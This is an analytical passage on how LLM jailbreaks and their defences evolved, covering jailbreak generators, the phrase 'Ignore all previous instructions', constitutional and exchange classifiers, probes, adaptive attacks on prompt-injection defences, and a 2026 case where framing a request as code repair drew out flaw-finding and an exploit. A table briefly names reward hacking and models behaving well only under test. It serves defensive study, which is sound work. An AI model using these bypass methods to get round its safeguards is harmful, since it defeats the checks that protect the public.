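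A mutation engine had an advantage over a jailbreak generator because each new copy of the virus would normally still work. A reworded jailbreak may fail, so the generator has to test it on a model. This doesn't take long. In Chu and colleagues' tests, GPTFuzz took an average of 338 minutes for 160 questions, or about two minutes each, and the slowest program took about 14 minutes per question. Chu and colleagues treat these times as rough because many of the programs relied on outside services.

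Jailbreaks generated by programs also kept working after repairs that stopped the ones people shared online. Chu and colleagues repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. After GPT-3.5 changed to a new version in February 2024, the shared jailbreaks largely stopped working, but those generated by PAIR, GPTFuzz and a program similar to PAIR remained fairly effective. GPT-4 changed little during the tests.

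A polymorphic virus has a constant body that a defence can search for, but a jailbreak does not. Its variants may share only the information they are meant to obtain, so a defence has to recognise that information in many different wordings.

### A prediction from computer security

In a January 2025 position paper, Williams-King and colleagues argue that developers are repeating a contest that defenders of computer systems have often lost. They draw six analogies, each with a lesson for AI.

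| Problem in AI | Precedent | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Users' text can override a developer's instructions | Memory corruption | Separate data from instructions |
| People search for new jailbreaks | The search for zero-day exploits | Make attacks cost more relative to defences |
| Developers add safety after the main training | Internet routing, which engineers had to secure after building it | Design for security from the start |
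| A model earns its reward in an unintended way | Network operators who announce false routes | Verify results separately |
| A model may behave well only during tests | Malware that detects a virtual machine | Don't rely on tests alone |
| A very capable AI could escape control | NASA's critical software | Use formal methods |

Only the top three rows bear on jailbreaks. Williams-King and colleagues write that attackers can produce a new prompt with little effort, while defenders need much more work to stop it and their defences generalise poorly. They also point to research on image classifiers, where some 9,000 papers had produced no satisfactory long-term defence against images altered to fool the classifiers. Attackers in that research usually had full access to the classifier, which makes defence harder than it is for a chatbot whose developer keeps the model private.

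Their most striking example is the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions". They write that it could break any system prompt on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. They also write that it got past ChatGPT's safeguards for 22 months, but that cannot be right, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than 20 months before July 2024.

The sources cited for the dates are a page on Know Your Meme, a website about internet jokes, and an article in The Verge about a new OpenAI defence. Neither is a systematic test of the phrase on successive models. The example is therefore better evidence that this type of attack remained possible for a long time than that the phrase always worked. The phrase also targets the system prompt, and overriding that prompt doesn't necessarily overcome refusals the model learned in training.

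OpenAI responded in 2024 by training models to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's. Williams-King and colleagues note that jailbreaks continued to exploit confusion between the two sets of instructions.

They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt "more principled defenses". Their argument draws on memory corruption, zero-day exploits and internet routing. The paper mentions malware only as an example of software that behaves differently under test, and does not consider how antivirus companies dealt with changing viruses. That history partly supports the prediction, since lists of known forms did fail, but for a time emulation made defense less work than attack.

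The prediction is hard to test unless "principled" has a fixed meaning, because people could call any defence principled after it worked. Williams-King and colleagues mostly mean systems designed for safety from the start, with mathematical proofs or estimated limits on the probability of harm. By that definition, a classifier that learned from examples and then withstood determined attackers for years would be evidence against their prediction.

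## November 2024 to December 2026: classifiers that generalise from examples

Two months before Williams-King and colleagues made that prediction, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to cope with imperfect defences. A developer would watch for new jailbreaks and, after seeing one or a few examples of a type, block similar ones too. Antivirus firms had also waited for samples, but Peng and colleagues wanted each repair to cover variants that nobody had written yet.

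### One example and a thousand variants

In this method, a language model summarises how a successful jailbreak works, then writes new jailbreaks in the same style for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 variants for each type of jailbreak, then trained a safety classifier on them, with harmless prompts for contrast. For the theatre's chatbot, the developer would start with the request for a thank-you speech and have a model write requests for toasts, obituaries and award citations that give away the endings of other plays.

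Kephart's procedure for virus signatures kept only the bytes that every copy shared, whereas a classifier can learn a looser resemblance.

Peng and colleagues tested six types of jailbreak on GPT-4o and two small open models, using the same classifier to check the prompts to each. They also prepared a second version of each type that they left out of the training data. For example, they trained the classifier on requests written in two simple codes, then tested it on requests in Morse code.

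After retraining on one example of each type of jailbreak, the classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the familiar versions and 93.6% on the unseen ones.

For comparison, the researchers had a model write text patterns that matched the same jailbreaks, like virus signatures with wildcards. The patterns also reduced jailbreak success on the familiar versions, by more than 15-fold after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on the unseen versions than the classifier did.

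When the classifier trained only on the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both versions. Adding all the variants lowered the rate to about 1.3%. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants helped less. It lowered the rate by about 40%, and some steps in between brought no improvement.

Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate the same as before retraining. They report a minimal increase in refusals on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. But they acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to WildChat, because the harmless training prompts also came from there. People who ask other kinds of questions might get more refusals.

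The classifier still needs an example of each type of jailbreak. It was retrained on examples of all six types in the test, so the results don't show how it would do against a seventh. The unseen versions were also fixed in advance, while a real attacker could study the retrained classifier and write a jailbreak to beat it.

The experiment also assumes that a developer can notice the first jailbreak by identifying harmful answers after sending them, even if checking every answer beforehand would be too slow or expensive. Peng and colleagues warn that detecting harmful answers afterwards may not be enough if a single one can do great damage. It works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer then has time to step in.

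### Training from written rules

A developer can also start from a description of what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built this way. Its "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language. For example, the rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A constitution for the theatre might allow the cast list and the plot up to the interval, but forbid revealing the murderer's identity in any form.

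A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category in the rules. Other steps translate them, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques. This material trains two classifiers, one to check prompts and the other to check answers. After each token, the second estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, so it can stop an answer before it is finished.

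To block something new, the developer edits the rules, generates more examples and retrains the classifiers. Unlike writing a virus signature, this doesn't require a sample of a successful attack, although the training material still draws on known jailbreaks.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimated that 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from an unprotected model. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody found such a technique.

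They did find partial jailbreaks. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level of detail. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the test rewarded only universal jailbreaks, because a technique that works on only some questions also reveals worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need reliable help with most of them. They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to ten in a row is:

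0.6^10 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

Assuming independence probably makes the defence look better than it is, because a technique that works on one question is more likely to work on a similar one, and an attacker can ask again or look up the missing step elsewhere. But some answers that counted as successes may have been of little use. The best reports mostly exploited the scoring, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

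The prototype was too strict for ordinary use because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude website. Anthropic then trained less restrictive classifiers and ran an automated test on 10,000 generated jailbreaks, in which the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

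So the 3,000 hours of human attacks were evidence for a version that refused almost half of all requests, while the 4.4% came from an automated test of a practical version that people had not yet tried to break.

Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge, held from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past the classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

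The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal without expertise could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas outside the challenge it could retrain them as soon as it noticed a new technique.

### Checking the question and answer together

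Further attacks on this design exposed a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. Suppose a visitor to the theatre's website tells the chatbot to refer to each character as a different fruit, then asks who did it. The answer, "It was the pear", looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the visitor's instructions. A visitor can also scatter parts of a question through a long, harmless text so that the prompt classifier doesn't recognise the question.

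These disguises make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested two of them on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without a disguise, but only 49% with one disguise and 32% with the other. A polymorphic virus loses no capability when it changes its appearance, because every copy does the same thing. But the gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

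Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which examines the request and answer together. Later versions ran it only on exchanges already flagged as suspicious. A smaller classifier did the flagging or, in the final version, a detector inside the main model. Cunningham and colleagues had people try to make each system answer eight questions, and counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five.

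| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with internal detector | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025. But the paper's own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one. The reduction in computing power is much clearer, since the final system needed about an eighth as much as the one before it.

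It is less certain that the final system was harder to break. If it had been no better than the two-stage system before it, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.74 high-risk jailbreaks on average. Assuming that such finds are independent, the chance of getting one or none would then be:

e^(−1.74) × (1 + 1.74) ≈ 0.48

A result this good would therefore occur about half the time even without improvement. At the old design's rate, the expected number is 3.7 and the chance of a result this good is about 12%. The experiment shows that Anthropic made the defence far cheaper without obviously weakening it, but does not show how much stronger it became.

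### Four counterparts of behavioural detection

Checking a model's answer is the closest equivalent of antivirus software watching what a program does, because the forbidden information has to appear in the answer however the attacker words the request. Sharma and colleagues measured how much each safeguard contributed, using a sample of prompts from the people who attacked the prototype. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no refusal training and 14% for one with it. Adding the prompt classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding the answer classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

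Checking answers stopped three quarters of the attacks that had passed the other safeguards. It was added last, so it might also have stopped many of the attacks that those safeguards had already caught. Success rates were low even without safeguards, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, so the answers were no longer harmful.

**Reading the model's internal state** resembles monitoring a program's system calls, because both methods use a record of the processing. Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, which multiplies numbers inside the model by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. They estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for one medium-sized open model, while even a small separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

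The probe produces a score for every token, and a single odd word could cause a false positive. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2 each, the average is:

(8 − 15 × 2) / 16 ≈ −1.4

With a threshold of zero, this passage would pass, whereas a run of high scores would not.

The training also had to handle answers that begin harmlessly and become harmful later. The label covers the entire exchange, so ordinary training would teach the probe to treat the harmless opening as suspicious. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues gave each position a weight that grows exponentially with its score, so the probe learns mainly from the passages that look most harmful. For example, a position scoring 3 counts about 150 times as much as one scoring −2.

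On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a much more expensive classifier. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. But the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, which is what makes a second check useful. The final system combines their scores:

combined score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

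If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is about −0.25. A low classifier score can therefore outweigh a mildly suspicious probe score, and a very high probe score can outweigh a classifier score that is wrongly low.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, identified the layers of a model that react most distinctively to jailbreaks, then skipped those layers when a prompt looked suspicious. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks and left the model's behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts. The result supports the idea that jailbreaks leave recognisable traces inside a model, though the test covered only one small model whose safety training had been removed. A practical defence would have to be much more accurate, because disrupting 6% of harmless prompts would annoy many users.

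**Following the conversation** matters because an attacker can respond to a refusal. In 2026, the networking and security company Cisco tested 15 models from five developers with single prompts and with multi-turn attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% over several turns. The success rate rose from low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4 and to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's Claude models.

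Longer conversations did not always help the attacker. Amazon's three Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate, about 8%. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest, 88%, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on cut that rate roughly in half.

Cisco's longer attacks also adapted to the model's replies, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of adapting from the effect of more turns. Many of the single-prompt successes involved profanity, hate speech or specialised advice, which developers may guard against less closely than instructions for weapons, so the percentages can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. They still show that testing with single prompts can rank models in the wrong order, and that a safeguard that examines each message alone will miss some attacks.

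**Account monitoring** covers everything a person does over days or weeks. Participants in the public challenge held more than 300,000 chats, an average of almost 900 each, and many of these were attempts to get past the classifiers. Few ordinary customers would make so many attempts. Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and retraining the classifiers if one of those users has found a gap.

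The evidence for this defence is still indirect, because the challenge did not include it. An attacker could divide attempts among many accounts or develop a jailbreak on another company's model first. Staff would also spend much of their time on innocent people, because attacks are rare and most alarms would be false, as they are in a company's network.

### Attackers who know the defence

Many defences looked strong only because their developers tested them on old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. The defences' developers had originally reported rates near zero for most of the 12.

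The researchers used a known kind of search, in which a program repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results, and kept and revised the most promising attempts. They chose a version to suit each defence and did not tightly limit computing power. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break some of the defences by hand.

Several of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a model reads on a user's behalf. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of its task. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%. Another defence trains the model on examples of known attacks. The success rate against it rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

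Four of the defences were separate classifiers. Three of them, including Meta's Prompt-Guard, failed against more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth failed against 71%. Prompt-Guard had done well against altered copies of shared jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' tests, but a program that kept searching could find attacks that did not resemble those jailbreaks.

Against some of the defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that developers can't yet rely on automated tests alone. They also see some value in classifiers, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

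Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were not among the 12 defences, and there are reasons to expect them to do better. An injected instruction to delete a file can look like an ordinary office message, whereas detailed instructions for a chemical weapon are unusual in almost any context. Anthropic's classifiers are also larger than those tested, and they check the model's answers. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program a classifier's confidence score for each decision, which would help an attacker improve a failed prompt. Users of a commercial chatbot normally learn only whether it answered.

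Even so, newer models can do very well against fixed attacks and poorly against adaptive ones. *aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety tests, scores models' resistance to attacks from 0 to 100. The table compares scores against two collections of fixed attacks with scores against PAIR, the jailbreak-writing program that Chu and colleagues also used.

| Model | Known jailbreaks | Encoded requests | PAIR |
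|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |

The five models score about the same against the fixed attacks, but PAIR succeeds far more often against some of them than others. PAIR was about three years old at the time of this test. The high scores of Claude 4.5 and Qwen3.5 show that developers can defend a model against an adaptive program they know about, which is easier than defending it against one they have never seen.

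### Known techniques and new ones

In FAR.AI's test of July 2026, developers differed widely in how well they handled jailbreak techniques that anyone could look up. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some carry the harmful request, and others disguise it or add to it. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

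The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker chose. The tests covered chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. A combination counted as universal if it passed FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold in at least one of these areas. The costs in the table are estimates for an attacker who tries random combinations until one is universal.

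| Model | Random (of 1,000) | Chosen by expert (of 500) | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

That makes 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok. The expert did better mostly by concentrating on a few effective building blocks, and succeeded in the same areas where random combinations had worked.

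Timm and colleagues rewrote the prompts for public jailbreak techniques instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording. The results for Grok and Gemini suggest that blocking exact wording leaves a technique available to anyone willing to rewrite the prompt.

Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on the earlier Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The developer may have strengthened the safeguards for biology without doing the same for chemistry or explosives, which would be another kind of narrow repair.

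In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls all of these weaknesses fixable because other companies already use defences against them. The contrast between the models supports this but doesn't show which defence caused it. The ranking is based only on resistance to attack. Anthropic accepts false positives with Fable 5, and a company unwilling to do the same might not match that model's result.

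Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations are universal. If a share q were universal, the chance of missing every one would be (1 − q)^1,000, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.3%. Out of 100 million combinations, 0.3% would be 300,000, so many universal jailbreaks could still exist.

The automatic scoring may also have undercounted successes. In a check against human judgements, it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, so a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, below the threshold of three quarters. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and the evidence that the other two models have no such jailbreaks is slightly weaker.

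A more important limit is that Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the model's replies. They write that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros in the table show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted recombinations of known techniques, but the test was not designed to find new techniques.

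Other evidence suggests that strong classifiers are weaker against attackers who develop new methods. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Researchers at Amazon also found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, though not necessarily a universal one.

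Even so, jailbreaking now takes more effort. The four universal jailbreaks that participants found for Anthropic's separate classifiers took them an average of 27 hours each, by their own estimates. The exchange classifier had only one, which took 100 hours. With so few cases, the exact numbers mean little, but they are far higher than the roughly two minutes GPTFuzz needed per question in 2024.

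Virus writers could test a new virus against a scanner on their own computers, where the antivirus company couldn't see their failed attempts. Someone looking for a new jailbreak for a commercial model has to send their attempts to its developer. An adaptive search may need thousands of attempts, and each one gives the developer a chance to notice the technique before it works.

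## June to December 2026: a jailbreak handled as a security vulnerability

In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak, three days after Anthropic released the model. Anthropic took the model offline for all its customers, trained a stricter classifier and brought the model back after 19 days. Software companies have long had customary deadlines for fixing reported flaws and a common scale for rating them, but AI companies had agreed on neither for jailbreaks. Several AI companies began drafting a scale after this dispute.

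### From release to suspension

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak.

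Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found that Fable 5 would identify software flaws if they presented the work as ordinary repair. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

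A source at Anthropic told Axios that on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The official letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get approval before giving access to any foreign national, even one living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

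A software vendor often has 45 or 90 days to write a patch and usually keeps selling the program in the meantime. Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the government demanded its removal.

On 26 June the government allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained the new classifier, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

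### How serious the jailbreak was

The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail, so most public information about its reasoning comes from unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by fixing the jailbreak or pausing access, instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

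These officials seem to have been judging the capability that the safeguards were meant to block. If a simple technique gets past the safeguards at one point, another technique might reach the model's most dangerous abilities. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Anthropic suspects no developer can currently provide them.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. Anthropic had earlier given access to Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond a government-approved list. The Washington Post reported that this damaged officials' trust in the company, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

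Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced. In the company's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, identified the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only a few minor flaws that were already known. Its 30 June account included the exploit, so Amazon's finding was somewhat more serious than Anthropic had first suggested, though weaker models could still produce the same result.

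Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security and a former Microsoft security expert, to review Amazon's report. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) recounts her conclusion that the model had done what defenders need it to do. She wrote that the jailbreak "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defence. About 100 security professionals, including some from Anthropic's competitor Google, signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls and arguing that other models could review code in much the same way.

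Moussouris reviewed a written report, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards directly, before and after the repair. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but this is a developer's summary of a government test.

The evidence supports Anthropic's position on what the jailbreak produced. Anyone with access to the weaker models and Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, and many outside experts found the result unsurprising. But the comparison can't resolve the officials' broader worry, because it covers only the output of one technique, not what a modified version might obtain.

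### The safety margin

Anthropic called the jailbreak minor largely because of the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The table gives Anthropic's examples and how it intends Fable 5's classifiers to handle each.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
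| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit, or finding flaws that other models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block many |
| Benign use | Fixing simple or known flaws | Allow |

"Dual use" means that the answer is useful to both attackers and defenders. The safety margin lies mostly in the low-risk category but also includes some benign requests.

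An example with invented figures shows how a margin can limit a jailbreak. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 by how dangerous they look, and every harmful request scores at least 70. The developer blocks everything from 40 upwards, which leaves a margin of 30 points. Somebody then discovers a wording that lowers any request's score by 20 points. A request that used to score 55 now scores 35 and gets through, but it was probably harmless. A request for ransomware drops from 95 to 75, and the classifier still blocks it.

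With this margin, a harmful request gets through only if its wording lowers its score by more than 30 points. A disguise that hides the subject completely might do that, and it might work better on some requests than on others. But the margin also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70. Antivirus analysts faced the same tradeoff when they decided how many mismatched bytes a signature should allow.

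Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 wider than for any earlier model, which affected users considerably. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted blocked questions as failures.

The loss was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards sent requests to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards affected about 15% of the tasks.

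Amazon's finding only partly fits the low-risk category. Finding flaws that weaker models can also find is low-risk, but Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use, and Fable 5 wrote one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic could still call the jailbreak minor because its definition of minor includes some jailbreaks that reach ambiguous requests beyond the margin. Officials who expected the classifiers to block all exploits had some reason to see the result as a failure.

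### What the 99% figure covers

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, but not enough to help an attacker.

This is good evidence that Anthropic stopped the technique as Amazon had used it. But its announcement doesn't give a figure for altered versions or the number of attempts behind the 99%. Peng and colleagues' experiment with retrained classifiers suggests that altered versions could succeed more often. After retraining, 6.4% of attacks using unseen versions of a jailbreak still worked, compared with 0.4% of those using familiar versions.

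Variants are particularly likely here because many everyday programming tasks require a model to notice flaws. A classifier can learn to recognise one such task as a cover for hunting flaws, but if it treats every such task as a cover, the model will be much less useful to programmers.

Persistence could also help an attacker. If the classifier missed exactly 1% of attempts at random, the chance of getting past it at least once in 100 attempts would be:

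1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

The real chance is probably much lower, because a classifier that blocks a request once will usually block it again, and Anthropic could notice someone who kept trying. Still, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in tests run by the security company Gray Swan and published in December 2026.

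When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, so a blocked user might get much the same answer from the weaker model. This fallback makes sense if the classifier is meant to keep people away from abilities that only Fable 5 has, but it would make little sense if the answers in Amazon's report were dangerous in themselves.

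The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is consistent with Moussouris's warning about defensive work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards of the next version, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. The company had kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks, and its safeguards still blocked requests more often than Opus 5's. Better classifiers can apparently reduce the false positives that a wide margin causes, although these measurements are Anthropic's own.

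### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than the tools already available. Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

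The sum of the four scores determines the initial level. Assessors may raise it, for example if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon or if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used Java software. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak might have scored 4 for capability gain and 5 across the other three axes, for a total of 9. These scores are invented for the example.

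If the same jailbreak produced the same output today, its capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The other five points would then no longer count, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

A software flaw's CVSS base score doesn't fall in this way when more scanners can detect the flaw. An unpatched program is just as easy to break into no matter how many people know about the flaw, so a fixed score makes sense. A jailbreak, by contrast, gives an attacker help, which is worth less if the attacker can get it elsewhere.

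If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score zero or close to it for capability gain, even though it was easy to use and newspapers had described it. The scale supports Anthropic's side of the dispute, and Anthropic drafted it after the dispute began. An official could object that a jailbreak with no value today may be a step towards a more dangerous one. The draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise the level of a jailbreak that is worse when combined with other known ones.

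A baseline that moves with the available tools also makes one company's scores depend on its competitors' safeguards. If a competitor releases an equally capable model that is easy to jailbreak, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds less to what attackers can already do, so the jailbreak's score falls even though the public is in more danger. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* similarly argues that the security of the whole system depends greatly on the weakest models attackers can reach. The score may still help Anthropic decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it would be a poor measure of overall risk.

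### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyber jailbreaks. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Kumari reports that the Forum also planned to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

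The four scores, each from 0 to 3, are close to Anthropic's axes. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic scores 0 for capability gain if attackers can already hire someone to do it just as well. A score of 3 means the jailbroken model is about as useful in an attack as one without safeguards.

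| | CVSS version 2 | Anthropic's draft | Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates | Software flaws | Cyber jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks |
| Result | 0 to 10 | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
| Main inputs | Three for ease, three for damage | Two for gain, two for ease | Two for severity, two for likelihood |
| Calculation | Fixed formula | Sum, which assessors may raise | Sum, with capability gain as floor and ceiling |
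| If other tools catch up | Basic score stays the same | Score falls | Score falls |

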